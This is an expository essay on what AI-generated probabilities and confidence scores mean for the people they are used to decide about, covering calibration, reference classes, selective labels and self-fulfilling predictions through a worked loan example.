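# What an AI system's stated confidence should mean to the person it decides about

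## Background: what a stated confidence is and whom it concerns

A stated confidence is a number or phrase an AI system uses to indicate how likely an outcome is or how sure it is of its answer. A bank's software may put an applicant's risk of default at 24 percent, a hospital's may give a diagnosis with 90 percent confidence, and a court's may estimate the chance that a defendant will miss a hearing. The decision-maker is the person or institution that acts on the output. The decision subject is the person the decision is about, who often does not use the system and may never see the stated confidence.

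Designers usually address the number to the decision-maker. *Making Sense of AI Risk Scores* (Cen, Siderius and colleagues) describes scores that go to banks considering loans, judges considering bail and employers considering job applicants. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the typical wording of a program that informs testimony on whether to commit someone to psychiatric care: the likelihood that this person will commit a violent act in the next several months is between 20 and 32 percent, with a best estimate of 26. The court reads this estimate about a person who may lose their liberty because of it.

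Chance also affects decision-makers and decision subjects differently. A bank that makes thousands of loans can absorb any single default if the total is roughly what it forecast, but an applicant has only one application. Cen and colleagues make this point about hiring, where most people get a single chance at a particular job. They add that if many employers use the same tool, a score that misjudges a qualified applicant can shut that person out everywhere. An applicant given a 20 percent chance of success might also reasonably ask whether the figure reflects their own record or the poor performance of the only other chemistry graduate the firm ever hired.

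### Four numbers that look alike

A similarity score measures how alike two items look to a system. According to NIST, the US standards institute, a phone that unlocks by face or fingerprint scores how closely a new sample matches a stored template and unlocks if the score passes a preset value. This procedure does not turn the score into a probability. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) warns against reading such scores as probabilities or as a "percentage match", because each developer uses its own scale. Scales of 0 to 1 and 0 to 100 are common, but others run from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3.

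Face recognition algorithms score similarity on very different scales, as Grother (2026) shows in *Face Recognition*, a talk from NIST's testing programme. Several algorithms compared photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One returned 6803.72 and another 0.4118, and both were strong matches. An older algorithm returned 0.562, which was a failed match. The results differ in how often photographs of two different people would score as high, which is less than once in two million comparisons for the strong matches and about once in 500 for the failed one. So the 93 percent similarity score that preceded a wrongful arrest in Florida, reported in Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, did not mean there was a 93 percent chance that the police had the right man.

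A predicted probability refers to an event, such as default within the term of a loan. The event will either happen or not, so someone can later compare a large batch of these predictions with what occurred. A number isn't a predicted probability just because it lies between 0 and 1. Cen and colleagues complain that the outputs of many neural networks are treated as probabilities for only that reason, with little evidence that they are probabilities in any verifiable sense.

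Many systems also pick a label, such as "will repay", and give a confidence that the label is right. When only two outcomes are possible, this adds no information because, as *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) notes, the probability of one outcome is one minus the probability of the other. A 30 percent risk of default is therefore the same forecast as 70 percent confidence in "will repay", even though the first sounds like a remark about the applicant and the second like a remark about the software. High confidence can also be bad news for the applicant, as when a system is 95 percent confident in "will default".

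The word "confidence" hides a further trap, because developers do not agree on how to compute it. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, audited two models, Laya and Jev, that choose among options written in ordinary language, and found three formulas in use under the one name. Take a forecast of 0.70 for one option and 0.30 for the other:

- The simplest formula reports the larger probability, 0.70.
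- Jev's formula rescales that figure so that an even split counts as zero. With K options it is (largest probability − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K), which here gives 0.40.
- A formula based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, gives about 0.12.

*Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) ran Jev on patient records, and for each clinical condition the model returned a label, a set of probabilities and the rescaled confidence. A patient who saw "confidence 0.40" beside one of two possible labels might well conclude that the label was probably wrong, even though the model had assigned it a 70 percent probability of being right.

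Verbalized confidence is what a language model writes when someone asks how sure it is. In one prompt from *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model has to rate, from 1 to 5, its confidence that a stamp is in a yellow case. One version of the puzzle rules out the other two cases, and another rules out only one of them. In the second version the chance is a half, but no rule fixes which point on a five-point scale stands for a half. Even a percentage is text the model generated, and whether it tracks anything has to be tested.

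### Calibration

No one can check a 24 percent risk of default against a single borrower. If the borrower defaults, the forecast allowed for that, and if the borrower repays, it allowed for that too. What one can check is a large set of forecasts, and the usual standard for doing so is calibration. A system is calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives probability p, the outcome occurs in a share p of them. With Y = 1 standing for "the outcome occurs", the condition is

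P(Y = 1 | stated p) = p.

If a calibrated system gives each of 1,000 applicants a 24 percent chance of default, about 240 of them default. Brom and Weigang stress that calibration describes groups of predictions and implies nothing about any single answer. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, writes that calibration gives the number of events that will occur "without telling you which ones".

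The definition applies to the probability of the outcome. A vendor may instead test whether the confidence in the label is calibrated, which is an easier test to pass. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) sorts the many definitions in use by strength and places confidence calibration near the bottom for outcomes that fall into classes. An invented example shows why it is weaker even with two classes. Suppose a system estimates a 30 percent risk of default for 100 applicants and a 70 percent risk for another 100. It labels the lower-risk applicants "will repay" and the higher-risk applicants "will default", each with 70 percent confidence. If 40 of the lower-risk applicants and 80 of the higher-risk applicants default, the label is right for 60 people in the first group and 80 in the second, or 70 percent of all 200. The confidence is calibrated, but the stated risk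 is ten points too low in both groups.

### Ana's loan

Suppose that Ana applies for a loan. The bank gains €1,000 if she repays it and loses €4,000 if she doesn't. If p is her probability of default, the bank's expected profit is

1,000 × (1 − p) − 4,000 × p = 1,000 − 5,000p.

The expected value of a loan is zero at p = 0.20. One default cancels the profit on four good loans, so the bank breaks even when four borrowers in five repay. Its threshold, the probability at which the decision switches from approval to rejection, is therefore a 20 percent risk of default. The system puts Ana's risk at 24 percent, so lending to her has an expected value of minus €200, and the bank rejects her.

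The same forecast amounts to 76 percent confidence that Ana will repay. She would most likely have been a good customer, and if the system is calibrated, so would about 76 of every 100 applicants the bank rejects at her level of risk. By the bank's own calculations, rejecting all of them is not a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, describe any such threshold as a decision to accept a certain risk of error. Ana has no part in setting the threshold, which they regard as an ethical choice.

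Apart from Ana's own circumstances, the bank's costs and the system's calibration could have changed the result. A lender that stood to lose €3,000 instead of €4,000 would have a threshold of 25 percent and would approve her on the same forecast. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a study of software that detects an irregular heartbeat, reaches the same conclusion for medicine, that a confidence score alone does not show whether acting on the prediction would help, because that depends on the consequences of acting and on whose priorities count. As for calibration, if only 18 percent of the applicants to whom the system gives a 24 percent chance of default actually default, lending to them would earn the bank an average of €100 each, and it is rejecting them, Ana included, because of an inaccurate forecast.

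### What Ana could do with 24 percent

People who want AI systems to give "actionable" information can mean at least three things. In Ana's case, they could mean information that helps her with planning, recourse or contestation.

When planning, Ana takes the forecast and the decision as given. She might postpone the purchase, ask her family for the money, or look for a lender with a higher threshold. She might also wonder whether she wants a debt that she has roughly a one in four chance of failing to repay. To plan, she needs a number that means what it appears to mean and lenders whose decisions she can predict. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, says inconsistent decision-making is unjust partly because it stops people from forming effective life plans around the systems they have to deal with.

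Recourse means changing one's circumstances so that a future decision comes out differently. If Ana also learns the threshold, the 24 percent helps a little, because she then knows that she has to bring the figure down by more than four points, but it doesn't show her how. For that, researchers usually propose a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have changed the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) give the example of a loan that would have been approved if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. They note that even this can leave the applicant stuck, since it specifies what would have to be different but not how to bring it about.

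Contestation means seeking to have a past decision overturned because it was wrong. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, someone who seeks recourse accepts the decision as correct, while someone who contests it starts from the possibility that it is not. Huang and Grote hold that the person's relationship with the institution also changes from cooperative to adversarial, and that different information becomes useful. If Ana learns that a higher income would have got her the loan, she can act on that. She can't change her age or her race, but if a different race would have got her the loan, she has strong grounds for demanding a review. Her grounds may also be as ordinary as an error in her credit file. A loan officer could hear her out about the error, as the textbook chapter observes, whereas an automated application may give her no way to raise it.

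A number can serve one of these purposes and fail at another. A well-calibrated 24 percent may be a sound basis for planning but give Ana nothing to contest. Evidence that the figure is unreliable would make it unsuitable for planning, but might be what she needs for an appeal.

Views therefore differ on how useful the number is to Ana. Höltgen's account of calibration supports the view that a calibrated number is useful because people who act on such numbers can foresee how their decisions will turn out overall. A contrary view, which builds on what Dawid calls the "groupist" understanding of probability, is that 24 percent describes a group of applicants who resemble Ana on paper, not Ana herself. Others think a system that is unsure about a case should leave it to a human. For those concerned with people's ability to contest decisions, doubt about the prediction matters mainly as evidence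 Ana can use to get the rejection reviewed.

This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it depends on three questions of fact. How closely does a language model's stated confidence match how often the model is right? What do people take a figure like 24 percent to mean? And what does the law allow someone in Ana's position to do with such a figure?

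## The view that a calibrated number is worth having

European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated processing. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asks what could justify such a right and ends by suggesting a different one. Huq rejects four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: that humans decide more accurately, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that machines treat people as members of a group, and that automation shifts power towards the state and large companies. Huq argues that human officials generalise from groups too, and that scattered individuals who each ask for a human reviewer will do little to correct an imbalance of power. Humans can also be much worse at the task. In 2018, under pressure from residents,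 Flint, Michigan, dropped a machine-learning tool that was good at finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate.

Huq thinks governments should not use machines where there is nothing measurable to predict, as critics say of tools that grade teachers, or where a decision calls for moral judgment. Within those limits, many government tools are badly flawed, and Huq wants the law to push agencies to fix them. Huq therefore ends by tentatively suggesting a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

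A case that Huq takes from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil shows the appeal of this idea. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, and she lost federal housing assistance as a result. The error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into the result. Under a right to a human decision, everyone in Taylor's position would have some chance of meeting such a person, but a right to a sound tool would spare many of them the error, including those who would never have known to complain.

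Huq means more by "well-calibrated" than statisticians do. The tool must not rely on flawed training data, and it must meet common industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. Huq's proposal covers only decisions by the state, so it would not apply to Ana's bank. But people can measure calibration in the statistical sense, and there is a mathematical argument that it is worth having.

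### Why it pays to act on a calibrated number

Suppose the bank knows nothing about an applicant except the stated risk p, and the system is calibrated.

1. Take all the applicants with the same stated risk. The bank can't tell them apart, so it has to apply the same policy to all of them.
2. Calibration means that a share p of them will default. Lending to them therefore earns an average of 1,000 − 5,000p euros each, which is exactly what the bank would expect if p were each applicant's true risk.
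3. Rejecting them earns nothing. The bank does best by lending if p is below 0.20 and refusing if it is above. Lending to a random half would earn half of what lending to everyone earns, so it can't beat the better of the two options.
4. The same reasoning applies at every other value of p. Total profit is the sum over all these groups, so no other policy that uses only the stated risk can earn more.

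*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls the guarantee in step 2 "no surprises" and the one in step 4 "no regrets". *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives the proof for any number of outcomes and any payoffs. It stresses that the policy is best on average, but not necessarily in each case.

Jessica Hullman, who studies how people use predictions, wrote in a 2024 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog that the result can seem close to a tautology. If we judge decisions by their average payoff, and the decision-maker has only the prediction to go on, of course a calibrated prediction is good enough to trust. Still, the result means in practice that whoever builds the system doesn't need to know what a default costs. Lenders with thresholds of 20 percent and 25 percent can use the same calibrated number,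 and each will do as well as the number allows.

### Checking the number

The bank needs outcomes to check calibration. Suppose it lends to all 1,000 applicants over three months, whatever their stated risk, and then waits until each loan is repaid or defaults. The figures are invented.

| Stated risk | Applicants | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Observed share | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
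| 5% | 400 | 20 | 24 | 6% | 1 |
| 10% | 300 | 30 | 36 | 12% | 2 |
| 24% | 200 | 48 | 36 | 18% | 6 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 35 | 35% | 5 |

The most common summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by the number of people in its row:

(400 × 1 + 300 × 2 + 200 × 6 + 100 × 5) / 1,000 = 2.7 points.

This figure limits how much the bank can lose by trusting the system. Each point of error changes the expected profit on a loan by €50, so an average error of 2.7 points can cost at most €135 per applicant. The actual cost is €20 per applicant, because the error leads to the wrong decision only in the 24 percent row, where the bank would turn away 200 people who would have earned it €100 each. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that expected calibration error sets an upper limit on the loss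 in any decision with bounded payoffs, though the limit is often loose.

The bank can also improve the figure without changing any forecast. If it merges the 10 and 24 percent rows, the combined row has 500 applicants with 78 expected defaults and 72 actual ones, a gap of only 1.2 points, and the calibration error drops from 2.7 to 1.5. Simeone lists two faults in the measure: it depends on the choice of bins, and it is often computed only for the label the system rates most likely, which is the easier test described earlier. The gap in Ana's row is suggestive but not conclusive, because with 200 applicants at a true risk of 24 percent, the number of defaults would differ from 48 by 12 or more about one time in twenty by chance. Gopalan and colleagues report that for systems that can give any value between 0 and 1, no finite set of records is enough to estimate the expected calibration error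 reliably.

### Calibrated and uninformative

A system can pass this test without using any information about individual applicants. In the invented data, 131 of the 1,000 applicants default. A system that gives every applicant a risk of 13.1 percent is perfectly calibrated on those records, since 13.1 percent of them do default. Simeone uses such a predictor to show that calibration differs from accuracy.

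The bank would be foolish to switch to it. With everyone at 13.1 percent, the bank would lend to all 1,000 and earn €345,000. With the original, imperfectly calibrated system, it would lend to the 700 people in the top two rows and earn €400,000. It would do best to keep the original system and correct it, so that 24 percent becomes 18 percent and so on. It would then lend to 900 people and earn €420,000.

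The original system puts Ana's risk at 24 percent, and the bank rejects her. The corrected system puts it at 18 percent and the uninformative one at 13.1, and the bank would approve her on either number. Both of these numbers are calibrated, but a stricter lender with a threshold of 15 percent would approve her at 13.1 and reject her at 18. A right to a number that is calibrated in the statistical sense would therefore not determine which number Ana gets. It would also need some requirement that the system use the information it has.

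### Calibration within groups and the "same meaning" dispute

Calibration across all applicants can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose that half of the people with a stated risk of 24 percent are women, who default at a rate of 18 percent, and half are men, who default at a rate of 30 percent. The average is right, but by its own calculations the bank should be lending to the women. Calibration within groups rules this out by requiring the stated risk to match the observed rate in each group g separately:

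P(Y = 1 | stated p, group g) = p.

Many writers on algorithmic fairness hold that a calibrated score means the same thing for everyone who is scored. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, finds this claim among philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists. The philosopher Brian Hedden writes that such scores have the same evidential value regardless of a person's group. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman describes the worry that if a high score means something different for black and white defendants, a judge doesn't know how much to trust it for any defendant.

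Hu rejects the claim because everyone belongs to many groups at once. In Hu's example, Emily is a white woman aged 20 with a risk score of 8 out of 10. The algorithm is calibrated by race and by age, so the outcome occurs for 80 percent of white people with a score of 8 and for 80 percent of 20-year-olds with that score. But it is not calibrated by sex, and the rate among women with a score of 8 is 67.5 percent. Among white women aged 20 with that score, it is 70 percent. Anyone who says Emily's 8 means 80 percent assumes that her race or her age is the right reference class, the group of people to treat as alike when working out her probability, but the calibration results don't support that choice.

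Checking calibration within more groups would not show that a score means the same for everyone, because only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within every group. For any other predictor, the people it gets wrong form a group in which the scores are off. Hu also argues that to know a score means the same for everyone, we would need to know the right reference class for each person. But if we had a method for finding it, we could look up each person's probability directly and would not need the reassurance.

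A defender of calibration can still make a weaker claim about groups, that a score of 8 means the same on average for white people as for black people. This follows from the definition of calibration, and it is useful. In the example of the men and women at 24 percent, a check by sex would have exposed an error that keeps the women from getting loans. But by Hu's argument, the defender can't infer "this is your risk" from "the scores are calibrated for people of your race".

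### When the decision-maker knows more than the number

The guarantee assumed that the bank knew only the stated risk, but in a bank branch, a hospital or a court, somebody usually knows more. Hullman and colleagues conclude that a calibrated probability is directly trustworthy only when the decision-maker has no relevant knowledge beyond the model's. In that situation, they add, full automation should give the best decisions. This supports Huq's argument where a human has nothing to add, but in Catherine Taylor's case, the person who rescued her found out something that the automated check had missed.

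Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that extra knowledge can make a calibrated number not just incomplete but impossible to use well in any sensible way. They count a decision-maker as rational if greater confidence, their own or the system's, never makes them less willing to act. They show that there are infinitely many situations in which the system is perfectly calibrated and the human's own judgment is informative, but every rational policy still falls short of the best one.

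In an invented example of how this can happen, a loan officer meets 400 applicants and comes away from each meeting either worried or at ease. Each cell covers 100 applicants and gives the share who default.

| | Officer worried | Officer at ease | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated risk 30% | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Stated risk 15% | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| All | 27.5% | 17.5% | 22.5% |

The system is calibrated, and the officer's instincts are generally sound, since the applicants who worry the officer default more often. But with a threshold of 20 percent, an officer who feels at ease should approve applicants with a stated risk of 30 percent and reject those with a stated risk of 15 percent. No sensible officer would do that or be likely to discover that it works. The best policy earns the bank €125,000. The best policy a rational officer could follow earns €100,000, by approving everyone except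 the applicants whom both the officer and the system consider risky.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. The pattern in the table is odd, and many real tasks may contain nothing like it.

To fix this, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose multicalibration, which requires a system to be calibrated within each of many groups at once, including groups that overlap. Computer scientists introduced it to make predictions fairer to subgroups, but here each group consists of the cases in which the human has a particular level of confidence. The officer records a judgment before seeing the stated risk, and the system then adjusts its figure so that it is calibrated both among the applicants who worry the officer and among those who don't. In the example, the system would give the four cells 50, 10, 5 and 25 percent, and the officer could simply follow the number.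 The authors prove that this kind of multicalibration is enough for a rational policy to come close to the best one.

For Ana, this would let something outside her file affect her score. If she tells the officer that she is about to start a better job, and the officer is reassured, the system takes that into account. But it would give the reassurance only as much weight as this officer's reassurance has usually warranted, and Ana would need to meet an officer in the first place. Multicalibration also needs far more data than ordinary calibration. Hullman and colleagues consider this requirement impractical in many common settings, such as diagnosis with a moderately long list of possible conditions. Hu denies that multicalibration restores the "same meaning" claim, since an imperfect system will still be miscalibrated for some groups, and one of them may be the group that matters for Emily.

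### Whom the guarantee serves

"No surprises" and "no regrets" are promises to whoever chooses the action, measured by that party's own gains and losses. For the bank, those are the €1,000 and the €4,000. The calculation leaves out what the loan is worth to Ana. Even if the 24 percent were perfectly calibrated, the bank would reject her, although she would probably have repaid.

A loan applicant benefits indirectly from calibration when the system has overstated her risk, since a correction could get her the loan and the bank a profitable customer. Her interests and the bank's diverge when the system understates her risk. An applicant whose stated risk is 18 percent when the observed default rate is 24 percent gets the loan because of the system's mistake, though whether that helps her depends on what a default would do to her.

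Ana can also use the number to decide whether to borrow at all. Suppose the loan is worth €2,000 to her if she repays it, and a default would cost her €8,000. At a 24 percent risk of default, borrowing has an expected value of minus €400, so she should turn down the loan even if another bank offers it. At 18 percent, the expected value is plus €200. Calibration therefore matters as much to her plans as to the bank's. But the proof covers someone who knows nothing except the number, and Ana fits that description less than anyone else involved. She knows whether her job is secure and whether her brother would help with a missed payment. She can use the stated risk only as a starting point and adjust it for what she knows.

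She also could not easily enforce a right to calibration. She would need evidence from the records of hundreds of other borrowers. The bank holds such records, but it may have none for people in her position.

### The loans the bank never made

The check on the 1,000 applicants worked because the bank lent to everyone. Ordinarily it lends only when the stated risk is below 20 percent, so it would have no outcomes for the two lower rows of the first table. One of those rows contains the six-point overestimate that leads the bank to refuse Ana a loan. On the remaining 700 loans, the calibration error is 1.4 points instead of 2.7, so the system looks better than it is. Both remaining rows also show the system understating the risk. A bank that used them to correct the system might well raise every stated risk, including Ana's, which is already too high.

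Past decisions determine which outcomes anyone sees, a problem researchers call selective labels. It affects courts as well as banks, since a judge learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the defendant is free. Mansouri (2026) reports in *Hidden Tails* that of 390,644 applications in 2012 to LendingClub, an American online lender, only 53,367 have a known repayment outcome. Another 180,903 came from people with recorded credit scores below 660, none of whom received a loan.

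More data of the same kind would not help. Mansouri imagines a population in which outcomes are known for a quarter of the people, and half of those outcomes are good. Forecasting a good outcome for everyone then looks as accurate as forecasting a bad one for everyone. But the first forecast is far better if all the unknown outcomes are good, and far worse if they are all bad. The records are the same in either case, however many there are.

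An analyst can state an assumption and see what follows. Mansouri's method limits how far the odds of the outcome may differ between observed and hidden cases that look the same on paper. Suppose the bank once accepted some applicants with files like Ana's, perhaps because they made a good impression in person, and 24 percent of them defaulted. If the odds among those it rejected could be up to twice as high or half as high, the rejected applicants' risk of default lies between 14 and 39 percent. That range includes the bank's threshold of 20 percent, so the bank can't tell from its records whether rejecting them was profitable. The method also needs at least some accepted applicants of every type, and a bank with a strict cut-off has none above it.

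Some analysts use the model's own ratings in place of the missing repayment outcomes. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, built a scorecard from approved applicants and applied it to 264 rejected ones. The scorecard rated 256 of them high risk, eight medium and none low. The study presents this as evidence that the rejections were sound and the past lending policy appropriately conservative. But no one knows whether any of the 264 would have repaid. The result shows that the scorecard agrees with the people who made the earlier decisions, but both could be wrong.

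Retraining on the accepted cases can make things worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) constructs a simple case in which a deployed model accepts only people who have good outcomes. Every new round of data then seems to confirm the model, and retraining pushes it to the most extreme setting available.

The direct solution is to collect the missing outcomes. In Mansouri's experiments with loans whose repayment was known, uncovering a well-chosen 16 percent of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61 percent of the ambiguity, while uncovering the same number at random removed 16 percent. A hospital can do this if its former patients have records elsewhere. But a rejected loan applicant has no repayment record anywhere, so the bank would have to lend to some people above its threshold to learn what happens. A right to a calibrated decision would mean little to rejected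 applicants unless it required lenders to make such loans, or at least to admit that they haven't checked their numbers above the threshold.

### Predictions that fulfil themselves

In medicine the outcome is usually recorded, but the prediction may have helped to cause it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it. They die sooner as a result, and the model then separates survivors from non-survivors even better than before. Anyone who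 monitors only that ability, which statisticians call discrimination, will conclude that the model is a success.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a simple setting with two types of patient and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one. They prove that a model calibrated both before and after its introduction has not changed survival rates, and they call such a model useless for decisions. If the stated probability matched each type's survival rate before and still matches it now, the rates must be the same as they were. Either the hospital treats these patients as it always did, or it has changed a treatment that has no effect on them. So a drop in calibration after a hospital adopts a model may be a sign of harm, but it may also mean that the model is helping patients survive more often than it predicted.

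The danger for patients comes when the model is next updated. Suppose that 40 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 percent without it. A model trained while everyone received radiotherapy predicts 40 percent survival for these patients. Once the hospital stops treating them, only 20 percent survive, and the prediction is 20 points too high. If the developers then retrain the model on the new records, it predicts 20 percent and is calibrated again, but the prediction is correct only because the hospital acts on it by withholding radiotherapy.

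*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) raises this concern about systems that learn from the results of their own advice, and suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) considers a rule that denies ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted survival below 10 percent. Survival among stem-cell transplant recipients might fall because the rule excludes them, and if the technology improved enough to save them, no one would notice. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) points out that even a prediction that changes no outcome can hinder learning. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the record looks the same as it would if the treatment could have worked.

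Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing such a model by randomly choosing which clinicians get it and comparing how the two groups' patients fare. They also recommend models that estimate the outcome under each treatment, which would be more useful to patients too. A patient told "40 percent with radiotherapy, 20 percent without" can ask for radiotherapy, which they might not think to do if told only "20 percent."

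## The view that a probability describes a group and not a person

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport attacked reasoning that risk tools still depend on. Suppose that 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. Allport denied that a particular delinquent from this group therefore has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. He argued that the delinquent is certain either to reoffend or to go straight, and that "the pattern of his life" determines which, not how often other people offend. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) quotes the passage and gives the standard reply that all decisions are actuarial, since teachers, doctors and admissions committees also judge each new case in light of past ones.

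The reply is right about how people decide, and Huq made the same point about officials, but it doesn't quite answer Allport. A doctor who treats the rate among past patients as this patient's own chance may be just as wrong as a computer that does the same. If Allport is right, 24 percent describes the bank's past borrowers, and Ana may fairly ask why it should count against her.

### Groupist and individualist readings

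Dawid sorts theories of probability by whether they start from groups or from individuals. On a groupist theory, a probability is a proportion. "24 percent" means that 24 in every 100 members of some set of applicants default, and the figure has no meaning until someone names the set. On an individualist theory, a probability attaches to a single event. One version treats it as a personal judgment. A forecaster who says 24 percent would bet on Ana's default at the corresponding odds, given what that forecaster knows. Another version treats it as a tendency in the situation itself, like the tendency of arsenic to kill whoever eats it. Dawid complains that this second version offers little guidance on measuring such a tendency, except by going back to frequencies in groups.

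The bank's number starts as a proportion, which the bank then applies to one person. For someone who thinks of probabilities strictly as frequencies, that step is legitimate only if Ana is identical to the other applicants in every relevant respect, which she is not. Someone who thinks of probabilities as personal judgments only needs to have no information that distinguishes Ana from the others, a condition statisticians call exchangeability. Dawid gives the example of an examiner who knows nothing about a large class of students and can sensibly use the overall failure rate as the risk for each of them, including one called Karl. If the examiner then learns that Karl is unusually bright, the class's failure rate stays the same but is no longer a sensible figure for him.

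This gives the bank a partial defence. The figure of 24 percent may be right for someone who has only the information the bank's software has. Ana knows more, so it need not be the right figure for her.

Dawid refutes a popular version of the groupist objection. Hart and two colleagues, who criticise tools that predict violence, imagined a card game in which the player wins unless the dealer turns up a diamond, so the player should win 75 percent of the time. They put the margin of error at 74 to 76 percent over 10,000 deals, 66 to 82 percent over 100 deals, and 12 to 99 percent for a single deal. They took the last range to show how little we can learn about one case from a group figure. But the success rate on a single deal can only be 0 or 100 percent, so the range describes nothing, and the chance of a win is still exactly 75 percent. Ana's 24 percent has a different problem, because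 there is no agreed list of the people she resembles, as there is of the cards in a pack.

### Ana's reference classes

Suppose that 200 applicants look like Ana to the bank's system, and 48 of them, or 24 percent, default. The application form also asks how long people have rented their present home, but the system doesn't use the answer. Ana has rented the same flat for nine years. Of the 120 applicants with long tenancies like hers, 12 default, or 10 percent. Of the other 80, 36 default, or 45 percent.

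A system that ignores tenancies puts her risk at 24 percent, and the bank rejects her. A system that uses them puts it at 10 percent, and the bank approves her and expects to earn €500. Both systems are calibrated, the first at its score of 24 percent and the second at its scores of 10 and 45 percent.

This is the reference class problem, which also applied to Emily's risk score. Dawid illustrates it with Sam, whose life insurer gets a different risk of death depending on whether it matches him with others on age, smoking or diet. The comparison can also be with a person's own record. Karl's risk of failing statistics could be the share of his other examinations that he fails, or the share of other students who fail statistics. Both are reasonable, and they will usually differ.

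Both of Ana's forecasts are correct relative to the information behind them. The tenancy forecast uses more information and separates good risks from bad ones, and Dawid says a forecaster who has the more detailed information should use it. The cruder forecast is the average of the finer ones. The 120 people at 10 percent and the 80 at 45 percent average 24 percent overall.

So perhaps the bank should keep adding information until it reaches Ana's real risk. Suppose it next looks at how long people have been in their jobs, and Ana has just started a new one.

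| | New job | Settled job | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tenancy | 10 of 40 (25%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |
| Short tenancy | 24 of 40 (60%) | 12 of 40 (30%) | 36 of 80 (45%) |
| All | 34 of 80 (42.5%) | 14 of 120 (11.7%) | 48 of 200 (24%) |

With both facts in the file, Ana's risk is 25 percent, and the bank rejects her again. A third fact might reverse the decision. Each added fact also shrinks the group, which makes the estimate less certain. The 25 percent comes from 10 defaults among 40 people, which is compatible with an underlying rate from about 14 to 40 percent, a range that includes the bank's 20 percent threshold. A few more details would leave Ana alone in her group, with no other records from which to estimate her risk.

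Dawid considers the hope that the figure would settle as more detail was added, and calls the value it would settle on "deep" risk. There is no clear reason why it should settle, and little evidence that it does. The idea defeats itself at the extreme, because someone who knew the position and speed of every molecule in the coin, the thumb and the table could perhaps predict the toss, and the probability of heads would become 0 or 1, as in Allport's example of the delinquent. Dawid suspects that no one really means information that deep, and that the chance of heads might well be stable at a more ordinary level of detail. Even so, we couldn't assume the same about Sam's death or Ana's loan.

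### A number that depends on the method

Höltgen goes further and argues that every probability comes from a prediction method with two parts. Someone first reduces the situation to a limited description, and a model then turns that description into a number. If either part changes, the number can change. Höltgen concludes that probabilities such as a person's chance of finding a job are "not properties of people". Even a casino's odds depend on a method. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that predicted roulette better than the usual odds do, by using a more detailed description of the same wheel.

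The description chosen for a person does not determine the probability on its own, since two mortality tables can give different chances of dying to the same 50-year-old man. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, measured how much estimates can vary when the description stays the same. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and tested them all on the same 100 patients. Every model used the same six facts about a patient, such as age and tumour size. The models differed in their type, how they handled missing or awkward data, which hospital supplied the training cases, and which cases were randomly sampled.

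When only the random sample varied, more data solved most of the problem. With 10,000 training cases, the middle 95 percent of the estimates for a patient spanned 4 percentage points on average. When everything varied, they spanned 39 points on average, and 99 for one patient. Doctors commonly recommend specialist surgery at a risk of 10 percent or more. On average, 11 percent of the models put a patient on the other side of that line from the majority, and raising the training cases from 400 to 10,000 lowered this by only one point. Yet the models were generally good at telling malignant tumours from benign ones. The 10,000 cases were synthetic, generated from the records of about a thousand real patients, but the study probably understates the problem, since every model used the same six facts.

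All of these writers think the numbers have some use. The actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. The figure apparently came from statistics on women with a faulty BRCA gene, and Dawid asks whether she was right to treat it as her own risk. Höltgen answers that she was, provided she understood that it came from one method and that another might have given a different figure. Höltgen denies that the reference class problem is a real problem, and argues that people should ask which sets of cases they need accurate totals for, then choose a method that is calibrated on those.

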